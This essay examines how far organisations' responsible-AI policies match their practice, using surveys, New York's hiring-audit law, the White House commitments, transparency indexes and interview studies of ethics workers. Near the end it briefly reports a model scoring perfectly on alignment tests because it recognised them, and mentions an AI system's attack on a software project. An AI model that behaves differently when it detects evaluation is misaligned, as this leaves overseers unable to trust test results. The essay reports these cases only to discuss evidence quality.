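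Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) compares organisations' practices with respondents' confidence in their own performance, and calls the gap the year's "most significant discovery". It was widest for human oversight, where 58% were highly confident that people could control or intervene in their AI systems and 23% had special oversight for autonomous or self-learning ones. But the full report has a figure that matches the confidence measure more closely, the 37% of organisations that had set up ways for people to intervene in AI decisions. Using it reduces the gap from 35 points to 21, which is still large and suggests that many managers are confident about controls they don't have.

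In 2026, Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reached the opposite conclusion. It reported that the nearly 250 organisations that had assessed themselves with the online version of the index were "not overstating their progress". They rated their ability to use AI responsibly at 5.9 out of 10 and scored 44 out of 100 on average. In the 2025 survey, organisations rated their capability at 7.4 out of 10 and scored 43.

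Both findings could be true, because the respondents were different. Fifth Quadrant recruited the 418 organisations through a commercial survey panel, whereas the 250 sought out a self-assessment tool and may already have suspected that they had work to do. The question also changed, from designing and building a responsible system to using AI responsibly. And 5.9 out of 10 is still well above 44 out of 100, although it is closer than 7.4. Overrating is clearest in the lowest group of the 2025 survey, the Emerging organisations, which averaged 16 out of 100 on the index and gave themselves 6.5 out of 10. The Leading organisations scored 81 and gave themselves 8.0.

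Fifth Quadrant also argues that the two samples must give a fair picture of the country because their averages are one point apart, but their distributions are quite different. Among the self-assessors, 31% were Emerging and 21% were Leading, compared with 17% and 12% in the panel. The strongest and weakest organisations both seem to have been keener to use the tool, and their scores happened to balance.

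The self-assessments do show which practices these organisations had chosen. The most common of the 45 practices was engaging business leadership on responsible AI (53%), and 45% of the organisations had set up a risk or governance committee. But only 17% had oversight measures suited to autonomous or self-learning systems, 20% had robust ways of detecting unintended effects or a decline in a system's performance after launch, and 21% had a way for members of the public, such as a job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring tool, to seek redress.

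### One in fifty or one in four?

Infosys, an IT services company, surveyed 1,500 senior executives in North America, western Europe, Australia and New Zealand. Its report, *Responsible Enterprise AI in the Agentic Era*, classed only 25 companies, under 2%, as leaders. The table shows this figure beside the other estimates.

| Survey | Name for the top group | Share | What it takes to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
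| BCG, 2022 | Leaders | 16% | Greatest maturity in scale and scope |
| BCG, 2025 | Fully mature | 25% | Not defined in BCG's article |
| Fifth Quadrant, 2025 panel | Leading | 12% | 70 out of 100, with half marks for plans |
| Fifth Quadrant, 2026 self-assessments | Leading | 21% | The same |
| Infosys | Leaders | Under 2% | Infosys's standards met on all four subjects |

Infosys has by far the strictest definition. A company has to meet its standards for trust, risk mitigation, data and AI governance, and sustainability. If 40% of companies passed on each subject and the results were unrelated, only 2.6% would pass on all four. Fifth Quadrant adds points instead, so a company can make up for weak fairness checks with good documentation.

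The estimates are closer when the thresholds are similar. Infosys has a second group, "followers", who met roughly three-quarters of the standards. Leaders and followers together make up about 17% of its sample. Fifth Quadrant's two figures for organisations scoring at least 70 out of 100 are 12% and 21%.

Company size explains some of the remaining difference. BCG's 2022 survey covered only organisations with more than $100 million in annual revenue, while Fifth Quadrant's included firms with as few as 20 employees. In Fifth Quadrant's survey, 21% of organisations with at least 1,000 staff were Leading, compared with 9% of those with 20 to 99. So perhaps a fifth of large companies say they do most of what is on such lists, and hardly any say they do all of it.

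These surveys provide less evidence about whether the work prevents harm. According to Infosys, the companies it classes as leaders lost 39% less money per AI incident than companies with less mature programmes, but that figure comes from 25 companies that reported their own losses. Companies with responsible AI teams of more than 25 people had 16% higher losses than those with smaller teams. Infosys suggests that large teams oversee more projects and notice more of what goes wrong. This is reasonable, but it also means that a company's incident count can rise because its practice has improved.

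### New York's law on hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed employers to use automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), penalties start at $500 for a first violation. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the law.

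The main number in an audit is the *impact ratio*, the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool passes 30% of men and 21% of women to the interview stage, the impact ratio for women is 21/30, or 0.7. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Auditors must calculate these ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool without violating that law, though the employer might well be violating older anti-discrimination laws.

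Auditors also have a lot of freedom in how they arrive at the number. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't settle whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision around it. Suppose recruiters always override the tool when it rejects someone with an unusual career. An audit of the tool and an audit of the recruiters' final choices could give quite different ratios, and either would satisfy the rules. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also reported problems with how reliable the data is and which groups the audits include. They work for Eticas, which has built software for these audits, so they have both experience of the subject and a stake in it.

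In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether job applicants could find an employer's audit report and its notice for applicants. Their 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 posted audit reports (4.6%) and 13 posted notices (3.3%).

The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace a person's judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so the 95% of employers with no report did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no report may use no such tool, have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", because the three cases look the same from outside. They also found that nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8. Either the tools were mostly fair, or employers with embarrassing results found reasons not to publish.

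A later audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, came closer to an answer. The city's department had looked at 32 companies and found one that wasn't complying. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. Nobody had ruled on these cases, but two reviews of the same companies should not differ so much. The department relied largely on complaints, which applicants can hardly make if they don't know that software rejected them, and it had received only two about hiring tools in two years.

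This case is evidence about decoupling under strongly coercive pressure, since employers faced a statute, a regulator and fines. Most still produced no visible sign of compliance, and the regulator seldom checked closely. Employers that did comply produced a number they had no duty to improve.

### The promises to the White House

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. Their promises included red-teaming their models, protecting the *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reporting publicly on what their models can and can't do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each of the 16 companies on public documents available by the end of 2024. A company got a point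 if the researchers found a document from it showing that it had done what the indicator described.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. This resembles the difference between early and late adopters in other fields, but the first group also included most of the largest developers, which have more staff to do the work and to write about it.

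Eight of the 16 companies got full scores on the four indicators for marking AI-generated sound and images, although they made no models that generate either. Leaving those companies out of those four indicators lowers the overall average to about 50%.

The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest average score. Wang and colleagues give it as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results, but their other figures support 17%. Of the 16 companies, eleven scored zero and three scored two out of three. If the other two scored one each, the total is 8 out of a possible 48 points, or 17%. An average of 22.9% would require 11 points, but the five companies that scored above zero got at most two each, or 10 in total.

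Two people scored every indicator independently and disagreed on nearly a quarter of the 480 scores. The whole team then resolved the disagreements, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to vague commitments such as "advancing privacy". They also gave companies the benefit of the doubt. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

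The study also has no baseline from before the companies made their promise. OpenAI and Anthropic were already testing their models for dangerous abilities before the White House asked them to, so a high score doesn't show that the promise changed anything. Melissa Heikkilä, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review*, had asked the first seven signatories about this a year after they signed, and six answered. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her article, there was more evidence of progress on red teaming, watermarks and safety research than on sharing information and public reports.

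### The transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large AI models on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to how often they enforce their rules on users. The average score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023, when the index began.

Each of those changes is partly due to method. In 2023 the researchers used only what companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies to send in reports, and the companies released new information on an average of nearly 17 indicators each, which produced much of the rise. In 2025 several companies sent no report, so the researchers gathered the information on six of them by hand. They also added new subjects and made several indicators stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model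 Transparency Index* (2025). Two of the four companies they added that year, xAI and Midjourney, came last with 14 points each.

So the fall from 58 to 41 does not measure how much companies stopped disclosing. But the changes in method applied to every company, and companies' scores changed by very different amounts. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Amazon 2. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the top three in 2025, had published its computing and energy use the year before but no longer did.

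IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. The five large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored higher, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before buying.

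Developers commonly published results of tests on their models' abilities and risks, but none of the 13 adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. Without that information, readers can't tell a capable model from one that had seen the answers. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both this index and the White House study, which used similar methods, so the two are not fully independent checks.

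### When does a missing document matter?

All three outside checks relied on documents, but a missing document means something different in each. The transparency index measures disclosure, so it correctly counts a missing document as a failure to disclose. In New York, a missing audit might be a violation, or the law might not apply. For most of the White House commitments, a zero means only that Wang and colleagues didn't find sufficient evidence, because the companies had promised to act but, with one exception, hadn't promised to publish evidence that they had.

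How much researchers can infer from the absence of a published document depends on how likely a company that does the work would be to publish it. Suppose that 60 out of 100 companies restrict which employees can access their model weights, and that half of those 60 describe the restrictions publicly. Researchers would find 30 documents, and 30 of the 70 companies without one (43%) would still have the safeguard. If 57 of the 60 published, only 3 of the 43 companies without a document (7%) would have it.

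A company may have good reasons not to tell thieves how it protects its models, so the low score on securing model weights is weak evidence of poor security. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws, however, have to be public, because a reward that nobody has heard of attracts no reports. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on that commitment, and for most of them the most likely explanation is that they had no such scheme covering AI.

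The existence of a document also proves less than it seems to. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had released about themselves, so a company that wrote well about modest work could outscore one that did more and wrote less. The survey figures have the same weakness. New York is the only one of these cases in which an official body rechecked the first inspectors' work on particular companies, and the number of suspected violations rose from one to 17.

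### What spreads first

The surveys and studies used different lists of practices, so nobody can rank all the practices together. The table shows one common and one rare practice from each. The first row comes from Stanford's AI Index for 2026, as cited in *Sceptical by design*, a discussion paper by Blasco-Arcas and Lee (2026).

| Source | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Blasco-Arcas and Lee | Policy on the use of AI, 75% | Monitoring for accuracy or misuse, under 50% |
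| Infosys | Documentation of key parts of AI development, 89% | At least five of seven safety measures, 4% |
| Fifth Quadrant, 2025 panel | Documentation of AI development, 49% | Checks on vendors' performance claims, 21% |
| Fifth Quadrant, 2026 self-assessments | Engaging business leadership, 53% | Oversight for autonomous systems, 17% |
| Wang and colleagues | Reports on what models can do, 16 of 16 | Evidence of empowered trust and safety teams, 2 of 16 |

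Documents and discussions come first, and checks on working systems come later. The Infosys row exaggerates the difference because it compares one practice with a combination of five. The two Australian samples differ on governance. In the 2025 panel, only 28% had engaged their leadership, close to the bottom of the list, and Fifth Quadrant complained that organisations could explain their AI but had no structures for governing it. A year later, the complaint was that organisations had committees and a strategy but no controls. Special oversight for autonomous systems was near the bottom both times.

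Cost explains part of this order. A company can write a policy in a week, while monitoring takes software and staff for as long as the system runs. But making a named person responsible for AI is almost free, and only 25% of the 2025 panel had done it, while 33% had a committee. Committees may be more popular because their members can share the blame. The size of the organisation also made less difference than would be expected if money were the main obstacle. Organisations with at least 1,000 employees had carried out 16 of the 45 practices on average, and those with 20 to 99 employees had carried out 13.

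Novelty is a weaker explanation. Experience probably helps, since companies that had used AI for at least four years scored 12 points higher than the rest. Many organisations also have no autonomous systems to oversee. Only 37% of the 2025 panel used AI agents, which makes the 23% with special oversight look less alarming. But that figure was also 23% in 2024, so it hadn't risen after another year of practice. Checking a supplier's claims isn't new either, yet only 21% did this, while about two-thirds used AI systems from outside vendors.

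Organisations seem much more likely to adopt practices that outsiders can see, but mostly when those practices make them look good. All 16 companies in the White House study reported what their models could do, but even OpenAI, which scored highest, did not earn the point for reporting limitations. In the Australian panel, 41% told customers, staff or other interested people that they used AI, and 25% publicly reported what it could and couldn't do.

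Blasco-Arcas and Lee describe how Meta put real controls on one part of its job advertising on Facebook while another part caused harm. Meta had restricted how advertisers could target job adverts, and advertisers could see these restrictions every time they placed one. But the algorithm that decided who saw the adverts still showed mechanics' jobs almost entirely to men and preschool teaching jobs almost entirely to women, and people scrolling through Facebook couldn't see the jobs it had left out. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France ruled in 2025 that showing the adverts in this way was discrimination.

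## Can the words bring the practice in later?

Many responsible AI programmes are so new that one with a policy but no tests might be a sham or might just be getting started. Some scholars of organisations think that talking about a problem relieves the pressure to solve it. Others think that public talk puts pressure on an organisation to do what it says, and helps the employees who want it to change.

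### Relief or commitment?

The organisation theorist Nils Brunsson argued that talk in one direction compensates for action in the other. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2020), in *Timely Hypocrisy?*, give his example of a council for gender equality. The council reassures everyone that somebody is dealing with the issue, so the organisation can postpone or abandon action. Brunsson considered this normal behaviour. Organisations can't meet all the demands they face, so they satisfy some people with statements and others with actions.

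Christensen and colleagues accept that this happens but think it is a poor general rule. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), they argued that a difference between words and action can improve corporate social responsibility (CSR). *Aspirational talk* is an organisation's description of itself that its practice can't yet match. Suppose a bank announces that it tests all its AI tools for bias when it has tested only two of the twelve. Customers can ask about the other ten, and an employee who wants a budget for testing can quote the chief executive. Eventually the bank may find it easier to do the tests than to keep explaining why it hasn't. One executive told the researcher Lisa Koep that public statements about social responsibility act as a "commitment device", according to Emerald Publishing's *Tweet this*.

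Both sides expect a gap between words and practice on the day of the announcement, so a single survey can't settle the argument. If Brunsson is right, people will ask fewer questions afterwards, and the bank will do less testing than similar banks that announced nothing. If Christensen and colleagues are right, the questions will continue and the number of untested tools will fall. A proper test would follow both kinds of bank for several years. The main studies of people who do this work in AI rely on interviews or a single survey, so they are better at showing how a practice starts or stalls than whether the gap shrinks.

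The theory of aspirational talk is also hard to refute, because its defenders can always reply that the practice will come later. Christensen and colleagues themselves give the awkward example of Hershey, Mars, Nestlé and Toms, which have all expressed support for ending child slavery, although cheap cocoa production in West Africa still depends on child labour. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) suggests that employees pay attention to a company's lofty self-description at first, but disengage if managers keep repeating it while practice still contradicts it.

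### The staff who push for change

Theorists use the term *institutional entrepreneurs* for people who try to replace an organisation's established rules and habits by finding allies and persuading colleagues. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) applied the term to AI ethics workers. They contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, of whom 21 had some connection with responsible AI, mainly as current or former staff of technology companies. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the sample may not be typical.

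Most of the ethics workers found their colleagues friendly, but they had trouble when their advice threatened a launch date or a target such as revenue or monthly users. Engineers who agreed to measure fairness wanted to know what score they had to reach, perhaps 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them. Companies also reorganised their teams so often that ethics workers lost the contacts they depended on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

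Ethics workers therefore had to rely on charm and persistence, and some feared for their careers. A man whom the researchers call Dave had started his company's AI ethics work. He left because he expected to discover a serious problem close to a launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection. Several interviewees thought people from marginalised backgrounds ran the greatest risk, and cited Timnit Gebru's departure from Google.

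In one respect these interviews support the case for aspirational talk. Companies under public criticism had published principles and hired people to work on them, and many of those people took the job seriously. But the public vocabulary was not always useful inside the companies. Kate, who had worked on AI ethics at several companies, very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams because she thought the words were loaded, and instead offered to help them make a better product. A researcher who searched meeting notes for "responsible AI" might miss some of her most effective work.

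Ethics workers tended to believe that product managers, who coordinate a product's development, had the real power. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs, about half of them product managers. Other staff see product managers as gatekeepers who decide what a company releases. The product managers saw themselves more as what Smith and colleagues call guardrails, people who uphold limits that senior managers set.

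Some of them also assumed that another team was looking after ethics. One was "just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". Brunsson attributed a similar reassurance to the equality council, but here the people reassured are the company's own staff. They may barely know the ethics team exists. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies, and of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

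### How a policy becomes a routine

*Recoupling* happens when a company's practice later comes to match its stated policy. According to Smith and colleagues, recoupling usually needs either outside pressure, such as regulation or public scrutiny, or commitment from top management. Ideally, that pressure or commitment then changes what the company rewards its staff for doing.

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, provide the most detailed account of the process in AI. Between February and July 2023 they interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics, or recently had, at eight technology companies. They asked separately whether ethics work had become routine and whether it had changed any products. The table uses their findings and those of Ali and colleagues to show how a company might get from a fairness policy to a fairer hiring tool, though real teams skip and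 repeat steps.

| Step | Who does it | What they need | Where it stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a team willing to try a bias test | An ethics worker | Time, personal contacts | Uninterested teams decline, reorganisations break contacts |
| Test one tool | Ethics worker and engineers | Data, access to the tool | No data on applicants' sex or race, no agreed pass mark |
| Make the test part of every release | Ethics team and a senior manager | Reusable software, an order that makes it compulsory | The manager leaves, or the company cuts the team |
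| Act on a bad result | Product team | Authority to delay, money for repairs | Launch date, revenue target |
| Keep the test working | A named owner | Maintenance time, good records | The people who understood the tool leave |

Ethics teams often began with whoever would cooperate. They built a measure for one product and, if it proved useful, turned it into software that other teams could use. At some companies they introduced an optional review before release. One interviewee remembered "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to take part. Later, with support from senior managers, the review became compulsory, and some teams attached it to the privacy and security reviews that every product already had to pass. Some teams also added fairness measures to the software engineers used to compare two versions of a product, so engineers saw the fairness results next to the business results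 without having to ask for them.

This is progress, because the practice no longer depends on one person's friendships. But Ahlawat and colleagues found that even a well-established routine often failed to change the product. One interviewee said, "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". A scientist brought in before a major launch learned that the product would ship in three months whatever the ethics team found. Many ethics workers didn't know how product teams had used their results.

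Measuring bias rarely interferes with anyone's goals, but fixing a biased tool can delay its launch or reduce its revenue. A company can therefore stop after the third step and truthfully say that it tests every release. Means-ends decoupling is the term for this situation, in which the company follows its policy but the hiring tool still rejects the same people.

Ethics workers were most successful when they could present a problem as a legal risk, a product defect or a response to a public crisis. Legal advice was especially powerful. One interviewee said that a single lawyer who called something a regulatory requirement could override any number of unhappy executives. A crisis gave ethics teams unusual authority for a short time, but the effects sometimes lasted. For example, one engineer's emergency measure for handling sensitive content grew into a broader project.

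Problems that fitted none of these descriptions usually had to wait. A manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get a repair done if it would hurt the product and there was no near-term legal risk. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result *minimum viable ethics*, after the "minimum viable product", the most basic version of a product that a company can release.

### Does having a policy help?

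Smith and colleagues' survey seems to show that policies make a large difference to practice. Of the 303 respondents, 46.9% had taken steps to protect data privacy, 25.4% had audited generative AI tools and 14.2% had done red teaming or similar tests. People whose employer had a policy on generative AI were much more likely to report each practice. The difference was largest for red teaming, which Smith and colleagues describe as up to 14 times more likely with a policy.

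The figure is an odds ratio of 14.44, adjusted for company size and industry. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 5% of people without a policy did red teaming, their odds would be 5/95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 14.44 gives people with a policy odds of about 0.76, so about 43% of them would do it. That would still be a large difference, but it would be between eight and nine times the share, not 14 times.

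The survey can't show that the policies came first. A company that already does red teaming may write a policy to describe it, or a cautious chief executive may introduce both at once. Respondents also reported their own behaviour, and Google paid for the research. The safest conclusion is that policies and practices often occur together, which is some evidence against the idea that policies usually replace practice.

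Smith and colleagues also distinguish practices that one person can carry out from those that need a team and a budget. A product manager can decide not to put customer data into a chatbot, but can hardly organise an audit alone. Clear incentives had a statistically significant association with every practice except two that people can often carry out by themselves, protecting privacy and making AI systems more transparent. The estimated odds ratio for those two was still 1.55, so incentives may matter there too.

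The interviews suggest that a policy makes it easier to object, but doesn't pay for an audit or protect the person who asks for one. Arjun, a product manager, said that when leaders show they expect care, other people feel free to raise their worries. But Jae, another product manager, pointed out that promotions depend on releasing products, so employees who stop a release without a way forward damage their own prospects.

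### When people already believe in the cause

Most of this evidence comes from technology companies, so the pursuit of profit may explain the gap. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) looked for the gap in a field with a strong social purpose. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they interviewed 14 people involved in AI systems for combating human trafficking, including researchers, police, charity staff and commercial suppliers.

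Ethical concerns still got lost, at four points. Some people didn't notice a concern. An investigator who looked for patterns in visa, travel and financial records had almost nothing to say when asked about racial profiling. Others noticed a concern but thought something else mattered more. An intelligence specialist, for example, put finding victims far above privacy. A third group wanted to act but lacked the means. One researcher wanted to spend time with the people who would use a tool for detecting forced labour, but had neither the money nor the contacts. Finally, some good ideas never reached a working system or didn't last. One interviewee described tools that organisations abandoned after staff left.

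Where concerns did shape a system, they led to specific design decisions. The designers of a chatbot for people who might be suffering exploitation assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, so they added a quick-exit button, left out user accounts and made conversations reset after two hours of inactivity. Another team decided not to collect photographs of workers, although frontline staff wanted them, because the risk of harm was too great. A member of that team credited the "luxury of time" at a research institute.

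Do-Ngoc and Carmel don't rule out money as a cause. One commercial interviewee said revenue had to come first, and another interviewee said a charity's real customer is its donor. Their study also relied on people's own accounts and did not include interviews with survivors of trafficking. Still, their examples show that goodwill is not enough when a team lacks time, authority or anyone to take over the work.

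These cases also raise a difficulty for the idea of recoupling. The chatbot's designers took protecting privacy to mean not collecting personal data, while the intelligence specialist took it to mean handling collected data lawfully. They differed because people work out what a principle requires while they build the system. A company could therefore close the gap between its privacy policy and its practice in two very different ways.

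### What happened in other fields

Studies of older subjects cover longer periods. In *Talk-action Dynamics* (2021), Christensen and colleagues describe research by Haack and others on the Equator Principles, voluntary social and environmental standards for bank lending. Public commitments exposed banks to pressure from activists, journalists and their own employees, and gradually became harder to ignore, a process Haack and colleagues called "creeping commitment". Livesey and Graham found that Shell's talk of sustainable development drew the company into dialogue with its critics and eventually led it to change some of its actions.

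But Christensen and colleagues also list Shell's later "Net Zero Emissions" ideal among statements that seem inconsistent with a company's business. Shell is thus an example both of talk that led to change and of talk that went far beyond any change. Case studies like these show that commitment can grow, but they don't measure how often it does.

American employment law shows another possible outcome. Lauren Edelman studied employers who could largely decide for themselves what compliance meant. They often created ceremonial structures that undermined the law. Ahlawat and colleagues explain her idea of *legal endogeneity*, that the law takes part of its meaning from the organisations it is supposed to regulate.

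Ari Waldman has applied this idea to privacy law. The European Union's data protection law gives companies six grounds for processing personal data, one of which is their own "legitimate interests". The law barely describes these interests, so company lawyers and compliance staff are the first to decide what counts. Waldman describes how judges can come to accept the result. They first mention a company's privacy structures in their decisions, then treat them as relevant to whether the company obeyed the law, and may finally treat them as proof that it did.

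The gap between law and practice then closes because the standard has dropped. Suppose a rejected applicant sues an employer over an unfair hiring tool, and the employer shows the court its responsible AI policy and two years of committee minutes. If the judge accepts these as evidence of fairness without asking how many qualified women the tool rejected, the policy has gained legal force, but it protects the employer. Ahlawat and colleagues expect AI law to be vulnerable to the same problem.

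Required paperwork does sometimes change practice. As Coglianese and Crum noted, toxic air pollution fell in American states that made factories plan how to prevent it. One likely reason is that pollution can be measured, so a plan that changes nothing is easier to expose. The hiring tool's rejection rates can be measured too, but only if the court or a regulator asks for them.

### What tips the balance

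The table lists the conditions that seem to matter most, with a judgement of how good the evidence is for each.

| Condition | Likelier result | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Senior managers provide money and reward the work | Practice | Moderate: interviews and a survey agree, but people were describing themselves |
| Officials enforce a specific legal duty | Practice | Moderate: ethics workers found legal risk their best argument, though New York's weakly enforced law achieved little |
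| A precise public promise meets persistent critics | Practice | Limited: mostly case studies of prominent organisations |
| The team has time and stays together | Practice | Limited: a few interviews |
| The company rewards only launches and growth | Symbol | Moderate: the same complaint recurs across separate interview studies |
| Courts judge a vague law by a company's documents | Symbol | Good for employment law, plausible for privacy, still a forecast for AI |
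| An announcement satisfies the critics | Symbol | Weak for AI |

The last row is Brunsson's own explanation, and the AI studies offer little direct support for it. They show talk without action, but the people interviewed mostly blamed deadlines, targets and lack of authority. The closest parallel to his equality council example is the product managers' trust that another team would deal with ethics. Interviews with employees may not reveal whether customers, journalists and regulators lost interest after an announcement.

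A promise may also need to become more precise over time. Christensen and colleagues think vagueness helps at the start, when an organisation is gathering support, but gets in the way once people have to carry out the plan. A bank might begin with "we will use AI fairly", but somebody must later turn this into a pass mark and a date.

Timing may also matter because of the "aspirational inflation" that Christensen and colleagues warn of, in which people hear so many ambitious promises that they stop expecting any of them to make a difference. If responsible AI is a fashion, people will ask fewer questions that put pressure on a company as the phrase becomes more common. Staff who want lasting change would then have only a few years to get a bias test into the release procedure and find someone with the authority to act on its results.

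## How can an outsider tell real practice from symbolic adoption?

A job applicant, a journalist or a customer can't sit in on the meeting where a company decides what to do about a bad test result. They have to judge from what the company publishes, how its products behave and what it shows the occasional visitor. Much of this can look good with little work behind it, so it helps to ask how hard each piece of evidence would be to fake.

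### Does the ethics office have any power?

*How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) is written for people who are neither AI experts nor company insiders. It defines *ethics washing* as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting in ways that sufficiently match it. The term is related to "greenwashing", which is about environmental claims. By this definition, a company that behaves badly but never signals a commitment to ethics isn't ethics washing.

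Some definitions of ethics washing depend on intention, but Biddle and colleagues judge only behaviour, because outsiders can observe it. A company can therefore be guilty of ethics washing even if everyone there is sincere. They don't settle how closely behaviour must match the claim, but they suggest considering the size of the gap and the harm it could do. Exaggerating tests for bias would therefore matter more for software that can lead to a false arrest than for software that recommends films.

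Many AI companies advertise an ethics office, and Biddle and colleagues call such an office merely symbolic if it has no power. They take their account of power from a 1971 theory by Hickson and colleagues, in which a department has power when other departments depend on it. It must meet three conditions, each at least to some degree:

- It copes with uncertainty. For example, it helps to decide whether to launch a product when nobody knows how users or regulators will react.
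- It is hard to replace, because its staff have skills that the company can't easily find elsewhere.
- It is central, meaning that its work connects with that of other departments and that closing it would quickly disrupt the company's main business.

Their main example is Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Google announced it on 26 March 2019 and said the council would consider hard questions about the company's AI principles, such as those raised by facial recognition. Its members were unpaid outsiders who were to meet four times a year and make recommendations that Google's product teams could ignore. Google dissolved the council after nine days, after people inside and outside the company criticised its membership.

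The council does badly on all three conditions. No decision about a product had to wait for its advice, so it wasn't coping with Google's uncertainty. Its members may have known things that Google's staff didn't, but Google could have found other academics to give non-binding advice. It wasn't central, since Google closed it without disrupting anything.

This verdict is partly a prediction, because the council closed before it could do any work. The critics who forced it to close also objected to its members. A council with equally little power but more popular members might have lasted for years, and Google could have cited it in its annual reports.

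Biddle and colleagues also suggest that outsiders ask whether a company's ethics office has ever refused to approve a project, what its budget is, and who can dismiss its members. They argue that a company that advertises its ethics takes on a duty to answer, so refusing to answer is evidence of ethics washing, though they accept that this evidence can mislead. Company lawyers stopped some of the people Ali and colleagues approached from giving interviews, and lawyers might also stop a company with a good ethics office from answering a journalist.

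### Power with poor methods

An ethics office can have power without being effective in promoting ethical values, although Biddle and colleagues claim that a powerful office must be effective at least to some degree. For example, an office might have the authority to block any hiring tool, but test every tool on a set of old applications that includes hardly any from women over fifty. The office would have power because it copes with uncertainty, would be hard to replace, and must approve every tool before it goes on sale. It could still approve a tool that unfairly rejects older women, which would be a case of means-ends decoupling.

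A law could make a useless office count as central. If the company needed the office's signature to sell its products, closing the office would stop sales, even if the office signed everything.

Biddle and colleagues describe three offices that have power but still allow ethics washing. One has too few resources, another waives its reviews when a deadline is close, and a third helps to cover up misconduct. They don't include an office that is honest but incompetent. They do ask how the company assesses the office's performance and what qualifications its staff have, but a company could answer both questions well without producing an error rate.

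An office without power can also do some good. Biddle and colleagues concede that even posters about fairness might lead a researcher to consider a problem, though they would still call the office that put up the posters performative. Kate, the ethics worker who avoided the word "ethics", relied on persuasion for her influence.

Accusing a company of ethics washing is also easy, and can be a way to avoid work. *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (Harcourt, 2026) warns that criticism of AI can obscure people's own responsibility for the values these systems embody. A hospital is in a weak position to call its vendor's ethics policy a sham if it never asked for test results before buying the product.

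### Six kinds of evidence and how to fake them

An outsider therefore needs evidence about results as well as power. The table lists six kinds of evidence that seem worth looking for, based on the earlier cases.

| Evidence | How a company could fake it | What makes faking harder |
|---|---|---|
| Published results that include failures | Publish only trivial failures, or ones it has already fixed | A list of planned tests, published beforehand, so that readers notice missing results |
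| Error rates | Test on easy cases, or train on near-copies of the test | The number and source of the cases, both kinds of mistake, and a repeat by someone else |
| A release that the company delayed or stopped | Present an ordinary engineering delay as caution | A threshold published in advance and a dated result that crossed it |
| A named person or body with authority to stop a release | Appoint someone who never refuses, or whom the chief executive can overrule | A record of refusals, and protection from dismissal |
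| Outside access with a right to publish | Choose friendly evaluators, show them little or remove their evidence | Evaluators who publish what they asked for and didn't get |
| Monitoring after release | Collect logs that nobody reads | Dated incident reports that explain what the company changed |

Reported failures are good evidence of real practice because a company has little reason to invent them. When the UK AI Security Institute published its investigation of Claude Mythos 5's attack on a software project, it disclosed that its own test had gone wrong. An organisation that cared only about its image would probably have kept quiet. But a company can choose which failures to disclose, and it may report three minor bugs to avoid disclosing a serious one.

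Error rates are harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0% error rate on Anthropic's alignment tests was misleading, even though nobody faked it, because the model recognised the tests. A buyer who wants to rely on an error rate should therefore ask for a test on their own data, which the vendor hasn't seen.

Counting incidents can make the companies that search hardest for them look worse, as the Infosys survey suggested. An outsider can learn more from how long each incident lasted and whether the same thing happened again.

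The list fits large developers best. A small clinic that uses one AI tool has no model release to delay, and no research group will ask to work in its offices. The clinic could still show that it once rejected a tool after a trial, or switched one off, and name the doctor who made the decision.

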